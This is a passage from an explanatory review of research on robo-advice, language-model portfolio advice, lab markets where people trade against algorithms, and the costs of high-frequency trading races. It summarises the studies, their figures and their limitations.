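| Money in an asset that nobody should buy | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors holding only the cash-like asset in week ten | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Advice roughly halved the loss, and carrying out the advice by default halved it again. Much of the second improvement came from overcoming inertia. Returns shifted the mix of assets every week, and many people who had to restore it themselves didn't.

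Others overrode the software deliberately. Asset D paid £120, £120 or £36 per £100 invested, depending on which of three equally likely outcomes occurred. A mix of the other three assets paid £123, £123 or £42 in the same cases, so buying D was a mistake whatever an investor's appetite for risk. One participant nevertheless told the researchers by email that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and promised to keep overruling the software. Investors in the default group also deviated further from the advice after a week in which every risky asset had lost money, although each week's draw was independent of the last.

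The losses in pounds are less certain than the purchases of D because Lambrecht and colleagues measured the losses against the best portfolio for each person's appetite for risk, which they estimated from a single choice among five lotteries. That estimate is crude, and somebody who overrode the software because they wanted more risk than it assumed would count as having made a mistake.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied real accounts at an Indian brokerage. In July 2015 the brokerage introduced a tool that used three years of past prices to calculate a better mix of shares for each client, who could then make all the recommended trades with one click. The researchers first compared clients' accounts before and after the clients used the tool. Those who had owned shares in only one or two companies roughly doubled that number, and their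 portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had owned shares in more than ten companies traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve.

The tool also weakened the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Before using it, clients sold winners at a rate about 2 percentage points higher than losers. Afterwards the gap was about 0.6 points, or roughly 30%, smaller.

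Clients might have tried the tool just when they had decided to invest differently anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues addressed this with the brokerage's phone records. On some days its human advisers called clients to promote the tool, so the researchers compared clients who used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The disposition effect weakened in this comparison too, but risk did not fall significantly. The comparison is still flawed because it excludes clients who answered but weren't interested, while those who missed the call probably include some who would have said no.

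*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) found that a large US service combining software with human advisers moved its clients out of individual shares and into cheap index funds. The clients' risk-adjusted returns improved, mainly because they took less risk.

### Advice from language models

Portfolio advice from a language model is harder to mark right or wrong, since two sensible portfolios can differ greatly in risk. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how far people moved towards the advice they received. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. After this, a randomly chosen half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Participants could then revise their own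 portfolios. The models had generated both portfolios in spring 2024 from the same product information.

About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Adding a short paragraph of reasons to the advice made no detectable difference.

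The advice changed how much risk people took, but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratio (the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility). People partly adopted the attitude to risk of whichever model they were given. Those who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect revised it as much as others did, but moved less toward the AI's. However, Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after the decision, so the beliefs may have justified the decision rather than caused it.

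Even a single model may not give everyone the same advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that language models' recommendations vary with the user's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. Some of this variation may reflect differences in what people ask for.

### Advice to professional analysts

Investment banks and brokerages employ analysts to forecast share prices and company earnings. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained software to predict share prices a year ahead from company filings and economic data, and compared its predictions with analysts' forecasts. Their dataset held 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts. According to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), a university summary of the published version, the software beat 54.5% of analysts' forecasts between 2001 and 2018. It did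 best when there was a lot of public information to process. Analysts did better with companies in financial distress and those whose value lay in research or expertise, where knowledge of the business matters more.

The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the software's data. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the software's own.

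In this test, the software received the analysts' opinions and worked out how much weight to give them, so nobody had a chance to ignore good advice or follow bad advice. That may be why the combination beat the software alone, while most people who get advice from software in experiments do not. Cao told Maryland Smith that the result showed how strong the outcome can be "when people work with AI", but no analyst in this test worked with the AI.

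Human input doesn't always help software, either. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), adding analysts' judgments to a group of AI programs that selected shares cut the best Sharpe ratio from 1.09 to 0.11, below the market's. The paper suggests the analysts overreacted and reversed their positions too quickly in volatile markets.

Cao and colleagues came closer to studying advice when they examined companies for which new kinds of data, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, became available at different times. Analysts need software to interpret such images. Once the data became available, analysts who covered those companies improved relative to the researchers' AI model, mainly at brokerages that had been hiring AI specialists. This suggests that the analysts benefited from machine help, though the test was based on whether they had access to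 the data, not on who used it.

Access to more information can also make forecasts worse. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) compared reports by US analysts from before and after December 2023, when the data provider FactSet added a generative AI assistant. Reports that cited FactSet afterwards drew on 26% more sources and more often came out within three days of a company's earnings announcement, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts with complex sets of companies to cover, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. A forecasting program that used the same information showed no such decline, so the analysts probably had more material than they could weigh. The data showed which reports cited FactSet, but not whether the analysts had used the assistant.

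Analysts who lose access to AI can also do worse. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. After the ban, Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts were less accurate relative to those of foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Both results make sense if AI helps analysts who have time to check its output and hinders those who don't.

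### Many advised investors in one market

All of this research treats the right answer, or the market, as unaffected by the advised person's decision. A hotel review is fake or genuine regardless of what anyone guesses. In the ten-week game, a random draw set the return on each asset, so the returns would have been the same even if all 742 investors had bought the same asset.

Cao and colleagues also used their forecasts to build a hypothetical portfolio, buying shares that the AI rated higher than analysts did and betting against those it rated lower. According to IR Impact, the portfolio would have earned 8% to 14% a year beyond the return that its risk explained. But the calculation used historical prices, which the portfolio's own trades could not affect.

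Studies of real accounts don't solve this problem. The Indian clients who answered the phone and those who missed the call traded in the same market. If the advised clients had pushed up the price of a share, it would have risen for both groups, so comparing them would not have shown the effect.

Crowding could reverse which way of delivering advice works best. Suppose an adviser tells each of the three traders in the earlier $1.00 example to buy 50 thousand shares. If software carries out the advice by default and nobody overrides it, each trader loses $25,000. If each trader moves only halfway toward the advice, as the people who revised their pension portfolios typically did, each buys 25 thousand shares and earns $6,250. Partial compliance was costly in the ten-week game, where investors could not affect one another's returns, but here it turns a loss into a profit. To detect such an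 effect, a trial would have to vary how many investors in the same market receive the advice, as well as which ones.

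## What happens when human traders face trading algorithms?

An investor can ignore a program's advice, but a program trading in the same market can affect human traders even if they ignore it, because it may buy the cheapest shares first or offer a better price than they do. Economists study this in laboratory markets, where people and programs trade with one another and the people earn money based on their profits. The experimenter decides what each unit is worth to each trader, and can therefore calculate how much everyone could have earned, which nobody can do for a real market.

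Das, Hanson and two IBM colleagues ran the first experiment in which human traders faced trading algorithms. They reported in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001) that the algorithms consistently earned more than the people.

### The IBM experiment

In a continuous double auction, as in a stock exchange's order book, buyers and sellers can post or accept prices at any time. In the laboratory version, each buyer privately learns the highest price they may pay for a unit, and each seller learns the lowest price they may accept. A trader's profit is the difference between that limit and the trade price.

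The experimenter knows all the traders' limits, and so knows the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, define efficiency as the profit traders made divided by the profit they would have made at that price. In one of their markets, the equilibrium price was 200, so a buyer who could pay up to 350 and a seller who had to get at least 50 would each earn 150 by trading at that price. If they traded at 215, the buyer would earn 135, an efficiency of 90%, and the seller would earn 165, or 110%. A group of traders that scores above 100% has therefore gained at the expense of others.

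People who trade only with people usually achieve close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, and very simple programs can too. According to a survey by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) got 99% from programs that picked prices at random but avoided trading at a loss. De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011) point out in *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review published by the UK government, that such programs miss the equilibrium price under other common patterns of supply and demand.

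IBM put six people and six programs in each market, with three buyers and three sellers of each kind. The programs used one of two strategies. One, called ZIP, aims for a profit margin and adjusts it based on what other traders do. The other uses recent trading to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. In most runs the programs acted about once a second and whenever somebody posted a price or traded.

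The programs won all six runs, with an average efficiency of 102.6%, compared with 87.6% for the people. People did about 15% worse by efficiency and 29% worse by average profit, while Bao and colleagues put the shortfall at about 20%. The IBM researchers had not expected this result, because people and programs had both come close to perfect efficiency when trading only with their own kind. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed far from equilibrium.

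The experiment had only six runs. De Luca, Szostek and colleagues checked more than 150 papers that cited it and found that nobody had repeated it for almost ten years. Two members of that team, De Luca and Cliff, eventually did. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, they then tested a newer strategy called Adaptive-Aggressive, which did better against people than either of IBM's strategies.

### Speed helps some programs and traps others

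IBM made its programs pause between actions so that people would have a reasonable chance of trading with them. Cartlidge and Cliff varied the length of the pause. Their markets also had six people and six programs, and every program ran the Adaptive-Aggressive strategy.

| Year and number of runs | Programs' pause | People's efficiency | Programs' efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, three runs | 0.1 seconds | 90.6% | 96.6% |
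| 2011, four runs | 10 seconds | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 2012, six runs | 0.1 seconds | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| 2012, six runs | 10 seconds | 98.1% | 98.5% |

In 2011, faster programs did not earn significantly more, but the people who faced them earned less, which lowered total earnings in the market. In 2012, the programs were ahead of the human traders at every speed, but by only 1.3% of profit on average, and speed did not significantly affect the efficiency of either group. Experience may explain some of the change. The 2011 participants had no particular knowledge of trading and took part once. Those in 2012 had studied trading programs or belonged to an investment society, and each played six times.

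The fastest programs changed who traded with whom. If traders met at random, half of all trades would be between two people or between two programs. The share was close to half when the programs paused for one or ten seconds, but significantly higher when they paused for a tenth of a second. A program that fast can accept another program's offer before any person reads it. Cartlidge and Cliff called the result tentative evidence that a market can split into a fast part and a slow part.

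In *Speed Traps* (2020), Peng, Shachat and colleagues found the same split with 746 students at Wuhan University. When ZIP programs acted about every second, 64% of trades were between two people or two programs, compared with 52% when the programs acted about every five seconds.

They also found that IBM's result was fragile. When people and fast programs made up equal parts of both sides of the market, as at IBM, the programs took 50.0% of the possible gains and the people 49.0%. The fast programs did better than people as buyers but worse as sellers. Human buyers also caught up quickly. On average, they earned 36 units less per period than programs with the same limits, but the gap shrank by about nine units each period and had nearly closed by the eighth and last.

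The fast programs did much worse when they were the only traders on one side of the market. In theory, buyers and sellers should each get about half of the gains.

| Sellers | Buyers | Sellers' share of possible gains | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 48.7% | 50.2% |
| People | Fast programs | 78.9% | 17.5% |
| People | Slow programs | 45.1% | 53.4% |
| Fast programs | People | 14.3% | 83.8% |
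| Slow programs | People | 43.5% | 55.2% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the fast programs' poor results to how quickly they improve their offers. A ZIP program that hasn't traded for a while offers a better price, and a fast one does so almost every second, so people can get a better deal by waiting. Even as the only seller, a fast program got just 33% of the gains from trading with human buyers, while a slow program in the same position got 86% and a person got 76%.

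Speed hurts other strategies less. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Gjerstad (2007) that used the second of IBM's two strategies. Patient programs again earned the most, but impatient ones still earned more than people, mainly because human sellers did badly.

### When news arrives during trading

In all these auctions, a trader's limits did not change during a trade. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) reports an experiment in which news arrived during trading. The experiment had 600 markets and 220 people. In each market, eight traders had 100 seconds to trade shares that would pay either 20 or 80 units with equal probability. Everyone learned the payoff between 40 and 60 seconds after the start.

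Five of the traders received 10 extra units for every share they held at the end. Each share they bought from the other three therefore raised the group's total earnings by 10 units. Those three started with 20 shares between them, so trading could add up to 200 units.

One of those three was a large trader with three times the usual shares and cash. In some groups, the large trader was a person. In others, it was a program that continually posted offers to buy and sell, as a market maker does. In the rest, it was a program that posted no offers and accepted other traders' offers whenever this was profitable. Participants in groups with a program knew that the large trader was a computer, but not how it worked.

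| | People only | Program posts offers | Program takes offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | 35% | 60% | 43% |
| Trades at prices that suit both types of trader | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| Combined earnings of the seven small traders, compared with people only | – | no significant change | 86 units lower |

The program that posted offers made the market better at moving shares to the people who valued them most, but it kept almost all of the extra gains. The program that took offers made no significant difference to total gains (the 43% could easily be chance) and left the human traders worse off. They lost 86 units, which is large compared with the 200 units that trading could add. The loss was only about 2% of their final wealth because most of that wealth was what they had started with.

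The program made this money by trading against offers that the news had made outdated. When bad news cut a share's value to 20, for example, the program could still sell to somebody who had offered 50. In the first second after the news, markets with this program had about 2.5 more trades than markets without it, nearly all of them against outdated offers. People became more careful in later rounds, and the number of these trades fell.

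A fund would still have reason to prefer the program that took offers, because it earned 49% more than the other. Researchers would not have seen the harm in the figures they usually collect from real markets, because prices became more accurate and less volatile with both programs, and the bid-ask spread did not widen significantly with either.

The programs also narrowed the earnings gap between human traders. In markets without a program, median earnings were 15% higher for traders who scored high on a short test of reflective thinking than for those who scored low. In markets with a program, the gap was 6%. Low scorers earned significantly more with a program than without one, and high scorers earned less.

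### People who run their own robots

Customers of Robinhood and other brokers decide whether to use a trading program. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) gave students in Melbourne the same choice. The experiment had 137 participants in 17 sessions, four of which allowed only manual trading.

Participants traded a share that paid an average dividend of $0.50 in each of 15 periods and was worthless afterwards. It was therefore worth $7.50 at the start and $0.50 less after each period. Everyone knew this, but people in such experiments regularly pay far too much before the price collapses. A participant could start a robot that posted offers at a chosen price, or one that accepted someone else's offer once it reached a chosen price. Depending on the session, participants could stop their robots at any time, could not stop them until the period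 ended, or could not stop them early and also paid a penalty if they failed to start one.

Robots did not keep prices closer to the share's true value. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues had expected them to, because choosing a robot would make people think ahead. The average trade was $1.79 away from the true value in manual sessions and between $1.61 and $2.09 away in the three kinds of robot session, and the differences were not significant. Bid-ask spreads were wider with robots for the first ten periods.

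Sudden jumps and crashes in price were also more common, on average, in early trading with robots. In one session, participants started 35 robots in the first period, but no more than five ran at once because people kept stopping one and trying another. After the researchers allowed for differences between periods, however, only the sessions with a penalty had significantly more sudden price moves than manual trading. There were only four manual sessions, so smaller effects would be hard to detect.

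Robot users did not earn more on average, but those who also traded a lot by hand did, perhaps because people who know when to use a robot are also good at manual trading. Traders as a group could not earn more, because the dividends fixed their total earnings.

In *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022), robots were much more useful. Participants could gain from trade by spreading their risk, and each robot calculated what another share was worth to its owner at that moment. The owner set the robot's margin, but the robot could never make a trade that left the owner worse off. People achieved 55% of the possible gains with manual trading alone and 84% when robots were available.

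The weakest third of manual traders benefited most. Their gains rose from 5% to 74% of what an ideal market would have given them. The best third's gains fell from 108% to 98% because other traders made fewer mistakes that they could profit from.

### Why the results differ

Who controls the program affects the result but does not determine it alone. People controlled the robots in both of the last two experiments, but the robots helped in only one. In that experiment, the robot had information about what a share was worth to its owner. In the Melbourne experiment, the owner had to choose the price, and the robot kept using that price even if the owner had guessed wrong.

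A program's effect also depends on how well people trade without it. In Peng and colleagues' auctions, people alone achieved 99% of the possible gains, so a program could do little except change how traders divided them. People alone achieved 35% in the markets with news and 55% in *For Better or For Worse*, so a program could increase the total gains there.

News makes fast programs that take offers dangerous to people. Without news, these programs have to find people whose prices were already poor when they posted them. Patience is worth more in such a market, as shown by the fast ZIP programs, which gave their profits away.

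A program that only takes offers also needs others to post them. In a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in the early 1990s, a very simple program beat far more complicated ones. It waited until the spread was small, a price was unusually good or time was running out, and then took the best offer, so its success depended on its rivals finding the right price. De Luca, Szostek and colleagues note that if every trader uses this strategy, nobody posts a price and almost all trading happens just before the close.

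### Three kinds of difference

Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways machines change what happens in a group. Machines act differently from people, which affects the outcome even if nobody knows they are there. People may act differently towards a machine than towards a person. People may also treat one another differently when machines are present, or when they only suspect that machines are present.

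An experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt (2003), which De Luca, Szostek and colleagues describe, helps to separate the effect of trading programs from the effect of knowing they are present. People traded only with each other in six sessions, alongside undisclosed programs in another six, and alongside programs they had been told about in the last six. Hidden programs made the market less efficient than it was with people alone, so the programs' own behaviour was harmful. Announcing them made the market more efficient. That improvement must have come from the people, although it is not clear whether they changed how they dealt with the programs or with each other.

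Attitudes to machines can affect trading too. In Corgnet and colleagues' markets, people who said they disliked robots made more mistakes and earned less when a program was present than similar people did in markets without one.

An experimenter can test whether machines change how people treat one another by announcing a program and then leaving it out of the market. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues report conflicting results on such announcements. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) found that prices became more accurate when people thought they might meet a program. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) told people that a program might trade, though none did, and prices did not improve.

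There is better evidence that people trade differently after trading with a program. Corgnet and colleagues' program only accepted offers and never posted its own, yet prices were about 47% less volatile with it than without it. They attribute this partly to people posting more careful prices after losing money to the program. Other people also traded at those prices, so the program affected trades it took no part in.

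Some people leave markets where they face algorithms. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe online auctions in which programs bid at the last moment. First-time bidders who lost to these programs were less likely to enter another auction. Laboratory markets don't show this effect because participants stay until the end of the session.

### Who gains in real markets?

Evidence from real markets on who profits from whom is less direct. Early studies disagreed about whether trading algorithms earned unusual profits. In their review of the research, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues report that Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012) found above-average profits among algorithms that take other traders' offers. Baron and others (2019) later found that profits depend on an algorithm's speed. Both findings fit the results from the laboratory markets with news. High-frequency traders' profits also appear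 to have shrunk over time, perhaps because fast firms increasingly compete with one another.

Goldstein, Kwan and Philip (2023) found that high-frequency trading imposes costs on traders who use other strategies. But one trader's profit does not prove that the other was harmed. In Corgnet and colleagues' markets, the program that posted offers made money without making people worse off on average, because it helped create the gains it kept. To tell such a case from exploitation, a researcher would have to know what each investor wanted from the trade, which trading records don't include.

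Trading records also omit programs that have not traded. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld (2013) in which offer-taking algorithms started only one in five of the trades that involved algorithms. In Melbourne, about 40% of the robots that people launched were of this kind. The share may be lower in real markets because many offer-taking algorithms are waiting for a price that never comes. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is a share of trades and the second a share of robots, and students may not choose as professionals do.

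In 2026 the finance economist Itay Goldstein (not the Goldstein of the 2023 study) said that, according to early theoretical work, people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases. He was discussing programs that learn their strategies by trial and error, whereas most of the profit studies concern fast programs from before 2020, so his claim does not necessarily contradict them. Laboratory results give the claim some support. People beat fast programs by waiting, and Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldman and Friedman (2010) in which people usually earned less than programs but could do better in crashes. However, none of those programs learned as current ones do, so the claim still needs a direct test.

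Any advantage people have is unlikely to come from reacting to public news. A customer who approves a limit order in the morning and leaves it in the order book during an earnings announcement is in much the same position as the people who offered 50 for a share that was suddenly worth 20.

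## Does competition between algorithms improve markets on ordinary days?

In the laboratory markets with news, one program posted offers and another took people's outdated ones. Real markets contain both kinds, so automation could make trading either cheaper or more expensive. If programs can post offers at lower cost than people and compete to do so, the bid-ask spread should narrow. If they mainly take outdated offers, traders who post offers will want a wider spread to cover their losses.

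In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) counted the electronic orders, cancellations and trade reports that the New York Stock Exchange handled for 943 companies from 2001 to 2005. For the largest companies, these messages rose from about 35 to about 250 a minute per company, and spreads fell over the same years. This is consistent with automation improving the market, but spreads also depend on how calm the market is, and cheap trading might attract algorithms rather than result from them. To test whether automation narrowed spreads, the researchers needed an event that increased automated trading in some companies' shares before others.

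### A change that reached some shares first

Until 2003, clerks on the exchange floor typed in the best buying and selling prices by hand. That year, the exchange replaced the typing with "autoquote", software that published new prices as soon as the order book changed, so trading programs could react much sooner. The exchange turned autoquote on for six heavily traded companies on January 29, for over 200 more during the next two months, and for all the rest on May 27.

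In March, some shares had autoquote and others did not yet have it. Suppose trading costs had fallen by 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) in the first group and by 0.8 in the second. We would attribute 0.8 of the fall to changes across the whole market and only the remaining 0.2 to autoquote. Hendershott and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 1,082 companies between December 2002 and July 2003, and allowed for lasting differences between companies. Message traffic in the most active shares grew by about 50% as autoquote arrived, too large an increase to be explained by people typing faster.

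They measured the cost of a trade as the gap between its price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. For the largest fifth of companies, autoquote lowered this cost by 0.17 basis points (about 5%), or 17 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Fewer shares were on offer at the best price afterwards, but the researchers calculated that even large orders almost certainly became cheaper overall. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011) reproduces the abstract of the published version, which draws the same conclusion for large companies in particular.

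The study found no clear effect for small companies. Most of them got autoquote on the last date, which left few others to compare them with, so algorithms may have helped them too without the test detecting it. The exchange also favoured large, active companies and those whose floor market makers welcomed new technology for early autoquote, rather than choosing at random. Those market makers might have been improving their service in other ways at the same time, although the early companies did not otherwise differ noticeably from the rest.

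### Who kept the savings

Lower trading costs need not mean lower earnings for market makers. Suppose a market maker sells a share at $10.02 when the midpoint is $10.01, and five minutes later the midpoint is $10.016. The buyer paid 1 cent above the midpoint, but the market maker would lose 0.6 cents of that if it bought the share back at the new midpoint. In general:

cost to the customer = what the market maker keeps + how far the price moves against it

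After autoquote, the price moved much less against market makers, probably because their programs changed outdated offers before anyone could take them. Some of the benefit went to customers as lower costs, but market makers also earned more per trade. This surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected competition between programs to reduce those earnings. They suggest that few firms had good programs in 2003 and that rivals needed time to build their own.

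The objection that the savings go to fast firms is partly right, but investors still benefited because their costs also fell. The 2003 result doesn't show how firms divided the savings once more of them had good programs.

### Are prices more accurate?

The case for algorithms rests on price efficiency as well as cheap trading. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) examined price efficiency using Nasdaq records that identified trades by 26 high-frequency trading firms. The records covered 120 US companies of different sizes in 2008 and 2009. The high-frequency firms accounted for about 42% of trading in the large companies' shares and 18% in the small companies' shares.

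The researchers used a statistical model to split each share's price into a lasting part and a temporary error. If a pension fund's buying pushes a share from $10.00 to $10.03 and the price soon falls back, the three cents were an error. If good news raises the price to $10.03 and it stays there, the change was lasting. Traders make prices more efficient when they buy ahead of lasting rises and sell during temporary ones.

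On balance, fast firms did both. In the shares of large companies, each $10,000 of unexpected net buying by fast firms was accompanied by a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points. This pattern came from trades in which they accepted other traders' offers. Trades in which others accepted their standing offers showed the opposite pattern, because other traders tended to buy from them just before the price rose. The overall pattern also held on the days with the largest lasting price changes.

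Carrion (2012), in *Essays in empirical market microstructure*, used Nasdaq data that identified fast traders and also found signs of better price efficiency but only small effects on spreads.

One benefit of accurate prices to investors is clear, because when fast firms sell while a pension fund is buying, the price rises less and the fund pays less. The benefit of anticipating lasting price changes is harder to judge, because the firms' trades predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. A company deciding whether to build a factory gains nothing from a share price that is right three seconds sooner. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some of the information might not have reached prices at all without these firms.

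Traders who sold to a fast firm just before a lasting price rise lost money. Brogaard and colleagues estimate that the fast firms earned about 43 cents for every $10,000 they traded, after exchange fees but before paying for staff and technology. At Getco, one of the few such firms with public accounts, costs were about two-thirds of revenue in those years. The researchers took these modest margins as a sign of reasonable competition.

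Unlike the autoquote study, this one had no comparison group. It shows what fast firms did in markets where they were already active, but it can't show what prices would have been without them. The data also leave out the trading desks of large banks, such as Goldman Sachs, and everything the 26 firms did on other exchanges.

Even economists who criticise high-frequency trading accept much of the case for it. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) write that the move from human to electronic markets has clearly made trading cheaper on the whole, though most of the decline in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms have kept spending on speed since then, but the three economists doubt that this spending benefits investors.

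### How the race works

The argument against the speed race comes from a model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013). In the earlier order-book example, news raised a share's value to $10.10, and the first firm to buy the 100 shares still on offer at $10.02 gained $8 at the market maker's expense. Economists call this kind of trade latency arbitrage (latency means delay), and traders call it sniping.

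Even if every firm reacts equally fast, a rival can buy from a market maker that is trying to withdraw its offer, because the exchange handles messages one at a time and may process the rival's order first.

The market maker has to recover the $8 from its other customers. If the share was worth $10.01 before the news, each one who buys 100 shares at $10.02 or sells them at $10.00 pays it 1 cent a share, or $1 in all. If eight of them trade for each piece of news, the market maker breaks even with its two-cent spread. If only four do, it has to charge each of them 1.8 cents a share, so the spread widens to 3.6 cents. The break-even condition is:

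customers per piece of news × half the spread = price jump − half the spread

The full model also includes traders with private information, who cause market makers further losses. But in this simple example, sniping is the only reason for a spread. If nobody could take outdated offers, competing market makers could cut the spread to almost nothing.

A faster market maker can sometimes withdraw its offer in time, but this doesn't narrow the spread. Suppose four firms are equally fast and one of them posts the offer. It withdraws in time in one race out of four and loses $8 in each of the others, so its average loss per piece of news is $6. After earning $8 from customers, it makes $2. Each of the other three firms also makes $2 on average, by winning the $8 in one race out of four. The first firm has no reason to narrow its spread, because it would then earn less than it could from sniping.

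### Why every firm buys speed

Now suppose that two equally fast firms share $10 million a year from such races, and that each can rent a faster data link for $2 million a year. A firm that is alone in having the link wins every race. Each firm's annual profit is then:

| | Rival doesn't rent | Rival rents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't rent | $5 million | $0 |
| Firm rents | $8 million | $3 million |

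Renting the link makes a firm $3 million better off whatever its rival does, so both rent it and earn $3 million each. They would have earned $5 million each if neither had rented it. If more firms join until there is no profit left, five firms end up paying $2 million each in rent, which uses up the entire $10 million they share.

Customers gain almost nothing from this spending. Somebody still takes the outdated offer, only slightly sooner, so the market maker still needs the same spread. The model therefore predicts that races will become shorter but not less profitable.

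Budish and colleagues checked this with a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over longer periods, but over a millisecond the connection disappears. A firm that sees one of them rise can buy the other before its price catches up. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but its profitability stayed the same. As the model predicts, competition had made firms faster without reducing the profits they were competing for.

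Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. But nobody could tell from a single pair of investments how much sniping there was in the whole market. With the total unknown, the writer Michael Lewis could call the market "rigged", while Bill Harts, an industry lobbyist, could call widespread latency arbitrage "a myth".

### Finding the losers

Ordinary trading records can't settle the dispute because they show only who won. If five firms try to accept the same outdated offer, only the first firm's trade changes the order book, so the records look the same as if a single firm had noticed the offer.

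The exchange, however, keeps a record of the four failed orders, because it has to tell each firm that its order arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all such messages from the London Stock Exchange, through the UK's financial regulator, for shares in the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. There were about 2.2 billion messages.

They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or withdraw the same offers at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message had to arrive too soon after the first to be a response to it, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

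| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average share, 100 largest companies | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading value that took place in races, 100 largest companies | 22% |
| Average value of winning a race | Just under £2 |
| Races won by six firms, 100 largest companies | 82% |

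Coincidence can't explain these numbers. If the messages had arrived at random at their average rate, fewer than four pairs a day in the average large company's shares would have been close enough together to count as races. The races were so close that in about 4% of them, the exchange received the loser's message first but happened to process the winner's sooner.

In practice, winning a race is less surely profitable than in the model. In 29% of races, the winner would have been losing money ten seconds later because the price had not moved far enough to cover what the winner had paid. Firms seem to race on signals that are usually, but not always, right.

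The racers in London also differed from those in the simplest version of the model. Traders taking an offer won about 90% of races, and fast firms rarely beat one another by withdrawing their offers in time. The six firms that won most often did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the offers taken. Most of the other offers taken came from slower traders, who seldom tried to withdraw them. Aquilina and colleagues consider this pattern closer to "rigged" than to "myth".

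Fast firms also lose from sniping. When somebody took their offers in races, the top six lost an average of 1.70 basis points, only slightly less than everyone else's 1.93. On trades outside races, traders who posted offers made a small profit. This is good evidence that races raise the cost of posting offers, as the model implies, and that being fast gives only limited protection. Brogaard and colleagues' data from around economic announcements are consistent with this. After good news, the fast firms as a group sold more through their own standing offers than they bought by taking other people's.

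### How much races add to the cost of trading

In London, the average trade cost a little over 3 basis points, measured from the midpoint as in New York. The profits from races came to 0.53 basis points of all trading outside them. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that trading would be about 17% cheaper without races. (Aquilina and colleagues also report that races account for about a third of trading costs. That figure is higher because it counts the whole price movement after a race, without subtracting the half-spread that the winner paid.)

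The 17% saving depends heavily on what counts as a race. If only messages within 50 microseconds of each other count, the saving falls to 7%. If the limit is 3 milliseconds, which includes firms with slower equipment, the saving rises to 42%. None of these estimates counts races in which the losers saw they were too late and sent nothing.

The estimate also assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to customers. In New York in 2003, market makers kept part of what they gained when fewer people took their outdated offers. If the same happened here, customers would save less than 17%, at least at first.

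The cost per trade is tiny, as defenders of high-frequency trading can point out. On a £10,000 purchase, 0.53 basis points is 53 pence, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households need not worry about it when they save for retirement. But a fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000. They estimate the total at roughly £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure. That figure is much less certain than the UK one because it assumes that races cost other markets about as much, relative to trading, as they cost London over nine weeks in 2015.

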